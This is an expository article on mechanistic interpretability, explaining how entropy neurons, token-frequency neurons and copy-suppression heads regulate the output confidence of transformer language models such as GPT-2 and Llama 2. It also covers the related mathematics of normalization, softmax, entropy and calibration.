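# Components that regulate confidence in language models: entropy neurons, token-frequency neurons and copy-suppression heads

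## How a transformer turns its last hidden state into probabilities

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next. The most capable models are transformers, which are networks of stacked layers. During training, an optimizer adjusts a transformer's numerical weights over a vast body of text until its probabilities fit the words that actually follow. The model's confidence in a prediction can vary widely, since the most likely token may have a probability of 99% or 9%. Since 2022, researchers have found parts of these networks, called confidence-regulation components, that mostly change the confidence and usually leave the most likely token the same. The best-studied kinds are entropy neurons and token-frequency neurons, both in a model's last layer, and copy-suppression heads, which lower the probability of a word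 that earlier layers predict and the text already contains. They all affect the output through a few operations at the end of the network, which are short enough to write out in full.

### From the residual stream to the logits

For each input token, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream. It starts as an embedding, a list of numbers specific to that token, and each layer adds its output to it without overwriting what is there. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) therefore describes the stream as a shared memory. Much of this research uses GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers and a residual stream 768 numbers wide. After the last layer, the vector at the final position, $x$, is the sum of the embedding and everything the model's components have added at that position.

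The first thing that happens to $x$ is the final normalization. In GPT-2 this is LayerNorm, which Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, write as

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x - m(x)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \epsilon}} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

Here $m(x)$ is the mean of the vector's entries, $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ is their variance, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The learned vectors $\gamma$ and $\beta$ rescale and shift each coordinate. If $x$ doubles, the denominator doubles with it, so the result hardly changes. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that subtracting the mean and dividing places every vector on a sphere of radius $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the width of the stream. Because this length is fixed, whatever a component adds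 along one direction leaves less length for the others. Newer models such as Llama 2 use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Both versions include the division, which is the part that matters for confidence.

Next comes the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a token's row with the normalized vector is that token's logit, its raw score:

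$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(x)$$

In GPT-2 this step maps 768 numbers to 50,257 logits.

### Softmax, loss and entropy

Logits can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that are positive and add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of 102, 101 and 100 would give the same probabilities, because adding a constant to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor. Since only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, researchers often report a logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus that of a chosen wrong answer.

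During training, the cross-entropy loss for each token is $-\log p$, where $p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. In the three-token example, the loss is 0.41 nats if the first token comes next and 2.41 nats if the third does. If the model gave the next token a probability of one in a thousand, the loss is 6.9 nats. The loss has no upper limit, so confident mistakes can make it very large.

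This loss has a property on which most of the subject depends. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, restate it as a standard result: on average, the loss is lowest if and only if the predicted distribution equals the true one. Suppose that after some phrase "Monday" follows 60% of the time and "Tuesday" 40%. A model that predicts 60/40 pays 0.67 nats on average. One that predicts 99/1 has the same favourite and pays 1.85. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, write the general case, for a true distribution $p_X$ and a prediction $q_X$ in context $X$, as

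$$L(q) = \mathbb{E}_X\, H(p_X) + \mathbb{E}_X\, \mathrm{KL}(p_X \,\|\, q_X)$$

The first term comes from the text itself, so no model can reduce it. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the predicted distribution is from the true one, and it is zero only when the two match. In the weekday example, the first term is 0.67 nats, and the rest of the overconfident model's loss comes entirely from its overconfidence.

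The $H$ in that formula is entropy, the usual measure of how spread out a distribution is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one token holds all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely (10.8 nats for GPT-2's vocabulary). The three-token example has an entropy of 0.83 nats out of a possible 1.10. High entropy means low confidence. Unlike the loss, entropy does not depend on which token actually follows. It equals the average loss the model would have if the next token were drawn from the model's own probabilities. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) therefore treats entropy as an uncertainty that should match the loss on real data.

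### Calibration

A model is calibrated when its probabilities agree with how often it turns out right. Guo and colleagues give the plain version: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. In symbols, with $\hat{Y}$ the predicted answer and $\hat{P}$ the probability the model attaches to it,

$$\Pr(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p$$

To check calibration, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence and plot each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. This plot is called a calibration curve, or reliability diagram. A perfectly calibrated model's curve follows the diagonal, and a curve below the diagonal indicates overconfidence. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

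Language models do very well on this test right after pretraining, the first phase of training on raw text. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the calibration error of the top prediction on recent web text. It was between 0.4 and 1.6 percentage points for ten Pythia models, ranging from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and between 0.6 and 1.3 for the base versions of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. They also fitted corrections to the output probabilities of 45 public models, which lowered the loss by less than 0.34%. A better correction might lower it further, since such a test only puts a lower bound on the error. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that base models are also well calibrated about the meaning of their answers, and attributes this to the same pressure to minimize loss.

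Calibration is good when a model predicts one token at a time from human text, but worse when it continues from its own output. Cao and colleagues found that in base models of up to 70 billion parameters, the entropy per token rises as the generated passage grows longer, to well above the loss on human text.

Calibration alone also doesn't make a model's predictions useful. The unigram distribution, which records how often each token occurs in the training text regardless of context, is extremely uneven. Cao and colleagues fitted a power law, in which a token's frequency falls as $1/\text{rank}^{\alpha}$, and found $\alpha$ close to 1 for two collections of prose and about 1.5 for computer code. A model that predicted the unigram distribution after every context would be fully calibrated, as Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out, but nearly useless. The distribution is still a sensible fallback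 when the context provides little information.

### Neurons and attention heads

Each layer of a transformer has two halves, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). A neuron is one entry in the hidden layer of an MLP. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, describe it by two sets of weights. The input weights $w_{\text{in}}$, with a bias $b$, determine the neuron's activation:

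$$n = \sigma(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x + b)$$

Here $x$ is the normalized residual stream as it enters the MLP. In GPT-2, the function $\sigma$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps strongly negative ones to nearly zero. The neuron then adds $n\,w_{\text{out}}$ to the residual stream, so the output weights $w_{\text{out}}$ set the direction of the update and the activation $n$ scales it. GPT-2 medium has 98,304 neurons. Only the final normalization, the unembedding and the softmax lie between the output of the last layer's neurons and the prediction.

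Attention moves information between positions in the text. An attention head at position $i$ computes a weight for each position $j$ up to and including its own, and the weights add up to one:

$$a_{i,j} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{x_i\, W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, x_j\, W_{OV}$$

In this notation, which Ferrando and colleagues use, the vectors are rows and $d_h$ is the width of the head. The query-key matrix $W_{QK}$ determines where the head attends, and the output-value matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what it writes when it attends there. The matrices can vary independently, so two heads may attend to the same word while one raises that word's logit and the other lowers it.

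The best-known example of a head with a clear function is the induction head, which continues repeated text. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the probability of "sat". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define it as a head that, on repeated sequences of random tokens, attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying). This works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training. The mechanism requires two heads in different layers. The first copies the identity of each token into the next position, so the position of "sat" also contains the information that "cat" came before it. The second, at the later "cat", uses that information to attend to "sat". *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025)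 explains that one layer is not enough because the earlier "sat" and the later "cat" initially share no information.

### Tools for taking a model apart

An induction head and its partner form a small circuit. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) treats the model as a graph, whose nodes are parts such as heads and neurons and whose edges are the interactions between them, and defines a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. The test is to switch off everything outside the circuit and check whether the model still shows the behaviour. The circuit in the paper completes sentences with the right one of two names, and uses 26 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small.

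Switching a part off takes some care. Setting its output to zero seems natural, but later parts may depend on its usual output as a constant background, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results that way. They used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a reference set of texts. The constant share of the contribution stays and only the variation disappears. For a last-layer neuron the operation is one line. Stolfo and colleagues write the altered final vector as

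$$x' = x + (\bar{n} - n)\,w_{\text{out}}$$

where $\bar{n}$ is the average activation. Recomputing the normalization, logits and loss from $x'$ shows what the neuron's response to this particular text was worth.

Direct logit attribution takes less compute because it needs no second run. The final vector is a sum and the unembedding is linear, so the logits split into one contribution per component. A neuron's contribution to the logit of token $t$ is $n\,w_{\text{out}} \cdot W_U[t]$, where $W_U[t]$ is the row for that token. The split is exact only if the denominator of the final normalization stays fixed, but every component affects it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their projections lack the proper scaling, and say the corrections they tried were complicated and led to similar plots. Omitting the scaling made little difference for their name-copying heads, but the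 method would mostly miss a component that acted mainly through the denominator.

Much of the confidence in these methods comes from toy networks, typically ones trained on modular addition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer without LayerNorm to output the remainder of $a + b$ after division by 113. Each input has exactly one correct answer. The trained network places each number on a circle at a few frequencies $w_k$ and adds the angles. It then computes each candidate $c$'s logit from terms $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which all peak together at the right answer. Five frequencies account for 95% of the variation in the logits, and removing them reduces accuracy to chance. The average loss on unseen pairs was $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ nats, which means the network gave the right answer a probability of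 almost 1. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that other training settings produce different circuits, and *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) extends the analysis to multiplication.

Models trained on natural text contain parts whose function is harder to identify. Their training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so large weights should persist only where they lower the loss. Yet Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in the last layer of a GPT-2 medium model that ranked fifteenth by weight size but had almost no direct effect on the logits. Wang and colleagues found attention heads that reliably lowered the score of the right answer.

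## Choosing a token and choosing how sure to be

The neuron with almost no direct effect and the heads that lower the right answer could reduce a model's loss even though they seem to do little to help it pick the next token. This is because a prediction has two parts, which token has the highest probability and how high that probability is. In the weekday example, the overconfident model got only the second part wrong.

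### Three ways to change the logits

Suppose a vocabulary has only three tokens and the text so far is "She flavoured the rice with". The logits are 4 for "saffron", 2 for "salt" and 1 for "the", so the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

One way to change this prediction is to multiply every logit by the same positive factor. The ranking stays the same, since the largest number remains the largest, but the odds change. The log-odds between two tokens equal the difference between their logits, so halving the logits halves every log-odds. "Saffron" goes from 7.4 times as likely as "salt" to 2.7 times, and the probabilities become 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. If $a$ is the factor, the entropy changes at the rate

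$$\frac{dH}{da} = -a\,\mathrm{Var}_p(z)$$

where the variance is that of the original logits, weighted by the current probabilities. A variance is never negative, so shrinking all the logits can only raise entropy or, if they are all equal, leave it alone.

Whether this helps depends on the text. If the halved version matches the true frequencies, halving lowers the average loss from 1.05 nats to 0.91. It raises the loss by 0.29 nats when "saffron" comes next, but lowers it by 0.71 when "salt" does and by 1.21 when "the" does. If the original prediction matches the true frequencies instead, halving raises the average loss from 0.52 nats to 0.64.

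Sampling temperature is a factor of this kind, but the user divides every logit by the same number in all contexts. Cao and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.95 down to 0.8 and found that these reduced entropy but increased the loss on human text. To be useful, a component has to shrink the logits more in some contexts than in others.

Another way is to shift each logit in proportion to the log frequency of its token, which moves the prediction toward or away from the unigram distribution:

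$$z_i' = z_i + b \log f_i$$

Suppose "saffron" makes up 1% of the training text, "salt" 9% and "the" 90%. With $b = 0.5$, "the" overtakes "salt" but "saffron" still ranks first. With $b = 1$, "the" ranks first. A negative $b$ favours rare tokens instead. The shift can therefore change the ranking, even though it depends on the context only through the size of $b$.

A component can also lower a single logit. Taking 1 off "saffron" leaves it in front, while taking 3 off makes "salt" the winner. The odds between the other two tokens stay the same in both cases. For a small change to one logit,

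$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_i} = -p_i\,(\log p_i + H)$$

so lowering it raises entropy only if $p_i$ is greater than $e^{-H}$, which is 0.59 here. A small cut to "saffron" makes the prediction less confident, and a small cut to "salt" makes it more confident.

| Change | Logits | Probabilities | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 2, 1 | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 | 0.52 |
| All logits halved | 2, 1, 0.5 | 0.63, 0.23, 0.14 | 0.91 |
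| Frequency shift, $b = 0.5$ | 1.70, 0.80, 0.95 | 0.53, 0.22, 0.25 | 1.01 |
| Frequency shift, $b = 1$ | −0.61, −0.41, 0.89 | 0.15, 0.18, 0.67 | 0.86 |
| "Saffron" lowered by 1 | 3, 2, 1 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.83 |
| "Saffron" lowered by 3 | 1, 2, 1 | 0.21, 0.58, 0.21 | 0.98 |

Halving all the logits and subtracting 1 from the logit of "saffron" have similar effects on the top probability and the entropy, but they affect the other tokens differently. Halving reduces the probability of "salt" from 2.7 times that of "the" to 1.6 times, while the subtraction leaves this ratio unchanged.

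### A test for confidence-regulation components

A confidence-regulation component is a neuron or attention head whose main effect is on how concentrated the output distribution is. To test for one, researchers can mean-ablate a component over many tokens and check whether the entropy changes a lot while the top token rarely changes. Stolfo and colleagues plotted these two quantities for the last-layer neurons of Llama 2 7B, using 4,000 tokens. One group of neurons stood out because it had a clear effect on entropy but very little on the top token. The test has no natural threshold, so "a lot" has to mean more than for other components in the same model.

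The test can be misleading when two tokens are nearly tied. If their logits are 2.00 and 1.99, subtracting 0.02 from the first swaps their order without changing the entropy. The test records a changed prediction, though the two distributions are almost identical. Recording the margin of each change as well would be fairer. Even ablating entropy neurons changes about 2% to 6% of answers, depending on the model, according to *Context Copying Modulation* (2025).

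A neuron that strongly raises one logit can be mistaken for one that regulates confidence if its token is already ahead. In the example, adding 3 to the logit for "saffron" raises its probability to 0.99 and cuts the entropy from 0.52 to 0.06 nats without changing the top token. In a text about car repairs, the same increase might put "saffron" in first place, so the sample has to include contexts where the neuron's token is not already ahead. A search for large rescaling effects could also pick up such a neuron, because it makes the final vector longer and so rescales every logit through the final normalization. Stolfo and colleagues therefore looked at the share of each neuron's effect that depends on the rescaling, which is small for a neuron that mainly boosts one token.

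The hardest case is a head that lowers only the leading token's logit. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies one such head, 10.7 in GPT-2 small, and defines negative heads as those that "primarily reduce the model's confidence in particular token completions". After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict another "love", and lowering that logit makes "war" more likely. A large enough reduction changes the top token, which in this example is an improvement. On the name-completion task, the negative heads lower the leading name's logit, but that name remains the top prediction.

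McDougall and colleagues also compared the entropy of the final logits with and without each head's output. Most heads in GPT-2 small lower the entropy, but head 10.7 stands out for raising it. It also reduces overconfidence, though they caution that this may be a side effect of suppressing naive copying rather than the reason such heads form. Head 10.7 clearly passes the entropy half of the test, but whether it passes the other half depends on the text, so copy-suppression heads are confidence-regulation components in a looser sense than entropy neurons.

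Entropy is an imperfect measure of confidence. Stolfo and colleagues acknowledge that they have no precise definition of confidence and use entropy and the distance from the unigram distribution as "rough proxies". Entropy can also disagree with another proxy, the probability of the top token. If two tokens have a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy is 0.69 nats. If one token has 0.5 and another 500 share the rest equally, the top probability is the same but the entropy is 3.80 nats.

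High entropy can also have different causes. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the input (for example, a question with several valid answers), from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge and could shrink with more training. Many words could follow "She flavoured the rice with", so a spread-out prediction there doesn't necessarily mean the model lacks knowledge. Entropy measured at one position doesn't distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty.

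### Confidence in a token and confidence in words

So far, confidence has meant the probabilities of the next token. A chat model can also write "I am 80% sure", which researchers call verbalized or stated confidence. The "80" in that sentence is itself a token with a probability. If a component halves all the logits at that position, other numbers become more likely, but "80" remains the most likely. Since no later layer uses an entropy neuron's output, the neuron can affect the rest of the text only by changing which token the model emits. It can spread probability more evenly across the possible numbers without making a lower number the most likely one.

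Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that the two kinds of confidence are "not interchangeable", since either can be well calibrated while the other is not. For example, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) reports expected calibration errors of 0.56 for stated confidence and 0.43 for token probabilities in African languages on AfriMMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. In English, the two errors were about equal.

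Such comparisons depend heavily on the context in which token probability is measured. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open models on four question-answering datasets. They kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed, and varied only the text before the answer when measuring its token probability. The answer's tokens had an average probability of 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, this difference in context changed whether stated or token-level confidence was better calibrated.

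Stated confidence also appears to have a partly separate basis inside the model. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examined a Gemma model's activations at the line break just after its answer. These activations explained 38% of the variance in stated confidence on top of what the probabilities of the answer's tokens explained.

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) searched the residual streams of three open models for the direction that best predicts accuracy and the direction that best predicts stated confidence. The two were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. Unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions would give a similar figure, so this is evidence that the two overlap little, not that they are specially arranged. With another method of finding the directions, the similarity reached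 +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence and −0.63 when it solved the problem in the same reply. Miao and Ungar also moved Llama 3.1 8B's average stated confidence on mathematics problems between 18% and 86% by subtracting or adding a vector built from the difference between confident and unconfident replies.

A model may be nearly certain of each token as it writes but uncertain of the whole answer, so that five samples give five different answers. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes semantic entropy, which groups several sampled answers by meaning and takes the entropy over the groups. With five samples, it ranges from 0 bits, when all five mean the same, to 2.32 bits, when all five differ in meaning.

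### Per-answer calibration and entropy calibration

Calibration as defined earlier is per-answer calibration, since it concerns only the model's top answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the example of a model that always has a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong. A separate measure, AUROC, captures how well confidence distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

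Entropy calibration applies to the whole distribution. Cao and colleagues call a model $\hat{p}$ entropy calibrated if its entropy equals its average log loss on text from the true distribution $p^*$:

$$H(\hat{p}) = \mathcal{L}(p^* \,\|\, \hat{p})$$

The equation above comes from the per-answer version, with the log loss in place of right-or-wrong scoring and the entropy in place of the top probability. Predictions with an entropy of $h$ should now have an average loss of $h$, and averaging over all predictions gives the equation.

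In the rice example, if the halved probabilities are the true ones, the original prediction has an entropy of 0.52 nats and an average loss of 1.05, so it is overconfident by 0.53 nats. For the halved prediction, both numbers are 0.91. A prediction can still be inaccurate when its entropy and average loss match. For example, a prediction of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 has an entropy of 1.04 nats, which is also its average loss if the true probabilities are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The two numbers can also match when averaged over many contexts because overconfidence in some cancels underconfidence in others.

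Cao and colleagues measure a model's entropy on text it generates and its loss on text people wrote. They attribute the rising entropy in long passages to small mistakes that build up as the model continues its own text. They cite a theoretical result that if the model's divergence from the true distribution is $\varepsilon$, its entropy at step $t$ can differ from its loss by as much as $\varepsilon + \sqrt{\varepsilon t}$. With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 nats, the gap can reach 0.11 nats at the first token and 1.01 nats at the hundredth. Pretraining computes the loss on existing text, so it trains a confidence-regulation component to make suitable adjustments on that text but doesn't directly correct the component when the model is continuing its own output.

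## Entropy neurons

An entropy neuron is a last-layer neuron that writes a large vector into directions the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero. This increases the residual stream's norm, so the final normalization divides by a larger number and every logit shrinks. Researchers developed this description over three papers from 2023 and 2024, the first of which suggested a different function.

### From regularizers to entropy neurons

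In *VISIT*, Katz and Belinkov (2023) built a tool that draws GPT-2's computation on a prompt as a graph. While browsing the graphs, they noticed neurons that seemed active on every prompt. They tested GPT-2 medium on 100 factual prompts such as "The capital of Norway is". In each of the last six layers, at least one of the 4,096 neurons ranked among the layer's 100 most active more than 85% of the time. These neurons had exceptionally large output weights. Katz and Belinkov also multiplied these weights by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens each neuron promoted. The resulting distributions were closer to uniform than those of other neurons, and at least one neuron in each layer promoted function words, which could not be right answers to these prompts.

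Katz and Belinkov guessed that the neurons act as regularizers, or as a bias that adds roughly the same vector to the residual stream every time. They did not test this by intervening on the neurons. The bias explanation could be tested by mean-ablating a neuron, which would change nothing if the neuron were a pure bias.

Gurnee and colleagues found such neurons again when they examined the neurons with the largest weights. Most of these fired on the token that marks the start of a text. The exception, ranked fifteenth, was neuron 945 in the last layer of a GPT-2 medium model. Its direct effect on the logits varied less from token to token than that of any other neuron in the model.

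To test the neuron's effect, Gurnee and colleagues fixed its activation at a series of values and compared the results with those for 20 random neurons from the last two layers. At higher activations, the denominator of the final normalization and the entropy of the prediction both rose sharply, while the rank of the correct token hardly changed. The loss rose when the model had been underconfident and fell when it had been overconfident. The researchers named it an entropy neuron and compared its effect to raising the sampling temperature.

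They also found a neuron in the second-to-last layer that writes in nearly the opposite direction (cosine similarity −0.886). Raising its activation lowered the denominator and the entropy, so they called it an anti-entropy neuron. GPT-2 small also contains such a pair.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledged two gaps in these experiments. Setting a neuron to an arbitrary value shows what it can do, but not what it does on ordinary text. Raising the entropy neuron's activation also sometimes lowered the entropy, which the temperature analogy doesn't explain. Stolfo and colleagues, whose team included two members of Gurnee's team and one of the two *VISIT* researchers, studied what these neurons do on ordinary text and worked out the mechanism.

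### How a write into the null space shrinks the logits

Split the final residual stream into two parts at right angles to each other. One part, $v$, lies in directions that affect the logits, and the other, $u$, lies in the effective null space. To keep the algebra short, multiply the learned scale $\gamma$ into the unembedding matrix and leave out $\beta$, which only adds the same fixed amounts to the logits in every context. Since $W_U u$ is almost zero, the logits are

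$$z \approx \sqrt{d}\;\frac{W_U v}{\sqrt{\|v\|^2 + \|u\|^2}}$$

The null-space part no longer appears in the numerator, but it is still in the denominator. When an entropy neuron becomes more active, it usually adds to $u$. This makes the residual stream vector longer, so the normalization divides by a larger number and all the logits shrink by the same factor.

Suppose $v$ has norm 10 and $u$ starts at zero. If the neuron writes a vector of norm 7.5 into the null space, the stream's norm rises to $\sqrt{100 + 56.25} = 12.5$. After normalization, the visible part is only 10/12.5 as long as it was before, so every logit shrinks by a fifth. In the rice example, the logits of 4, 2 and 1 become 3.2, 1.6 and 0.8. The probability of "saffron" falls from 0.84 to 0.77, and the entropy rises from 0.52 to 0.68 nats.

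A neuron couldn't easily do this by acting on the logits directly, because its output weights point in the same direction in every context, while the logits that need to shrink vary. The division in the final normalization solves this problem by allowing a single fixed direction to work in every context.

The same geometry suggests why these neurons tend to have large weights. The lengths of perpendicular vectors combine through their squares, so a small write barely changes the length of the stream. In the example, a write of norm 1 would lengthen the stream by only 0.5%. Halving the logits would require a write of norm 17.3, which is longer than the visible part.

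The effect also depends on what the null space already contains. If $u$ already has norm 7.5, adding another 1 in the same direction shrinks the logits by almost 5%, about ten times as much as when $u$ is zero. A write of 7.5 in the opposite direction cancels $u$, brings the norm back to 10 and scales every logit up by a quarter. An anti-entropy neuron can therefore work only if something else has put a component into the null space for it to remove. This could also explain the odd cases Gurnee and colleagues noticed. If the stream at some token contains a component pointing against the entropy neuron, increasing the neuron's activation at first shortens the stream and sharpens the prediction.

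### Finding the neurons from their weights

The null space in this account is only approximate, and Stolfo and colleagues had to show that GPT-2 small has one. They used the singular value decomposition, which factors the unembedding matrix as

$$W_U = U \Sigma V^{\top}$$

The columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions in the residual stream. Each has a singular value in $\Sigma$, which is the length of the change in the logits when the normalized stream moves one unit in that direction. If the singular value is zero, that move does not change the logits.

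GPT-2 small has 768 such directions. The singular values drop sharply around the 755th and stay close to zero after that, so about a dozen directions have almost no effect. Stolfo and colleagues found this striking because there are far more logits than directions, so every direction could have some influence. In the trained model, about 1.6% of the width is therefore almost unused for changing the logits directly.

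Before decomposing the matrix, they centred it by subtracting each column's average over the vocabulary from that column. This leaves the probabilities unchanged and ensures that a direction that raises all logits equally has a singular value of zero.

Two formulas then pick out candidate neurons from the weights alone. The first, which builds on the heuristic of Gurnee and colleagues, measures how unevenly a neuron's output affects the different tokens:

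$$\mathrm{LogitVar}(w_{\text{out}}) = \mathrm{Var}_t\!\left(\frac{W_U[t] \cdot w_{\text{out}}}{\|W_U[t]\|\,\|w_{\text{out}}\|}\right)$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity between the neuron's output weights and the unembedding row of token $t$, and the variance is taken over the whole vocabulary. LogitVar is high for a neuron that boosts a few particular tokens and near zero for one that affects all tokens alike. In the last layer of GPT-2 small, a few neurons have both a very low LogitVar and a large weight norm, and Stolfo and colleagues studied six of them more closely. All six write almost only into the dozen directions at the bottom of the spectrum.

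The second formula measures that overlap directly. If the columns of $V_0$ are the $k$ directions with the smallest singular values, the null-space fraction of a neuron is

$$\rho = \frac{\|V_0^{\top} w_{\text{out}}\|}{\|w_{\text{out}}\|}$$

$\rho$ ranges from 0 to 1. Stolfo and colleagues used $k = 12$ for GPT-2 small and $k = 40$, about 1% of the width, for Llama 2 7B. Because $\rho$ compares lengths, a neuron pointing in a random direction would have a $\rho$ of about $\sqrt{k/d}$. This is 0.125 for GPT-2 small, although the $k$ directions make up only 1.6% of the total. A neuron with a $\rho$ of 0.9 still has a visible part 0.44 times as long as the whole vector.

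### Freezing the normalization

Weights show where a neuron writes, but not whether the write matters or how it takes effect. Stolfo and colleagues tested both by mean-ablating each neuron twice. In the first version they recomputed everything, including the denominator of the final normalization. In the second they kept the denominator at its value before the ablation, so the neuron could affect the output only through the logits it raises or lowers directly. With $x'$ for the ablated final vector, the two measurements are

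$$\mathrm{TE} = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\mathcal{L}(x) - \mathcal{L}(x')\bigr|, \qquad \mathrm{DE} = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\mathcal{L}(x) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{frozen}}(x')\bigr|$$

TE is the total effect on the loss, and DE is the direct effect. The quantity $1 - \mathrm{DE}/\mathrm{TE}$ estimates the share of the total effect that goes through the normalization.

In the example with norms of 10 and 7.5, suppose the neuron's average write is zero. Ablation then removes the null-space part, and the norm falls from 12.5 to 10. With a recomputed denominator, all the logits grow by a quarter and the loss changes. If the denominator is frozen, the logits don't change, because the removed vector had no direct effect on them. The direct effect is therefore zero, and the share is 100%.

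The test on GPT-2 small used 25,600 tokens of web text and compared the six selected neurons with 100 random ones from the last layer. The total and direct effects differed substantially for the six entropy neurons but not significantly for the random ones. For some entropy neurons, the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. Across the whole last layer, the neurons with the largest $\rho$ also had the largest share of their effect running through the normalization. Since $\rho$ is a property of the weights and the effects were measured using the model's activity on real text, this agreement is good evidence for the mechanism.

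This experiment also suggests that the neurons do more than add a constant bias. Mean ablation changed the loss, so the variation in their activations across text must matter, though their average may still act as a bias.

The measure averages absolute changes in loss, so it indicates how much a neuron matters but not whether it helps. The share is also not a true percentage, because it can be negative. This happens when the direct effect and the effect through the normalization change the loss in opposite directions, so that freezing the denominator makes the change larger. It is safest to use the share to rank neurons within a model and to treat comparisons across models as rough.

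### A hedge on ordinary text

To test whether entropy neurons help the model, Stolfo and colleagues measured the effect of one neuron on individual tokens. They chose one of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 small, number 2378 in the last layer (written 11.2378 because layers are numbered from 0). Whenever its activation rose above its average, they clipped it to the average and recorded how the loss on the next token changed. Unlike full mean ablation, clipping leaves activations below the average unchanged.

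The neuron's activity slightly raised the loss when the model had confidently predicted the correct token, and lowered it when the model had confidently predicted a wrong one. In one passage of web text, the model reached the fragment "Mes" and confidently predicted "otherapy", to make "mesotherapy". The neuron became active at that point and reduced the loss when the text continued differently.

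Stolfo and colleagues call this hedging, and the rice example shows why it can help. Shrinking the logits by a fifth raises the loss by 0.09 nats if "saffron" comes next, but lowers it by 0.31 nats if "salt" does and by 0.51 if "the" does. If "salt" were the only realistic alternative, hedging would reduce the average loss whenever "saffron" was right less than about 78% of the time. The model gives "saffron" a probability of 84%, so hedging helps only where the model is overconfident.

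Clipping the strongest entropy neuron in Llama 2 7B, number 3228 in its last layer, produced the same pattern. It lowered the entropy, raised the loss on wrong predictions and lowered the loss on right ones. Neither experiment shows how the network detects contexts where lower confidence would reduce the loss. The best clue is that neuron 11.2378 becomes unusually active on repeated text.

### Differences between model families

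Stolfo and colleagues found last-layer neurons that write mostly into the null space in every model family they examined (GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma and Llama 2). About 80% of these neurons' effect runs through the normalization in GPT-2 small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only about 40% does in Pythia and Gemma 2B (30% to 40% according to another passage in the paper). More than half of the candidates' effect in Pythia and Gemma 2B is therefore a direct effect on the logits, so the name "entropy neurons" fits them less well. The study used smaller samples for the larger models, with 30 sequences of 256 tokens each for Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B and 100 for GPT-2 small, but a gap between 80% and 40% is still hard to attribute to chance.

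*Context Copying Modulation* extended the search to Phi-1.5, Mistral 7B, Pythia 1.4B and Llama 3 8B, and selected neurons with a low LogitVar and a high $\rho$. These made up fewer than 0.2% of the last layer's neurons, with only 12 in Phi-1.5, for instance. Entropy neurons in GPT-2 have an unusually high weight norm, but the candidates in Llama 3 8B had a lower norm than other neurons, so the paper dropped high norm as a criterion.

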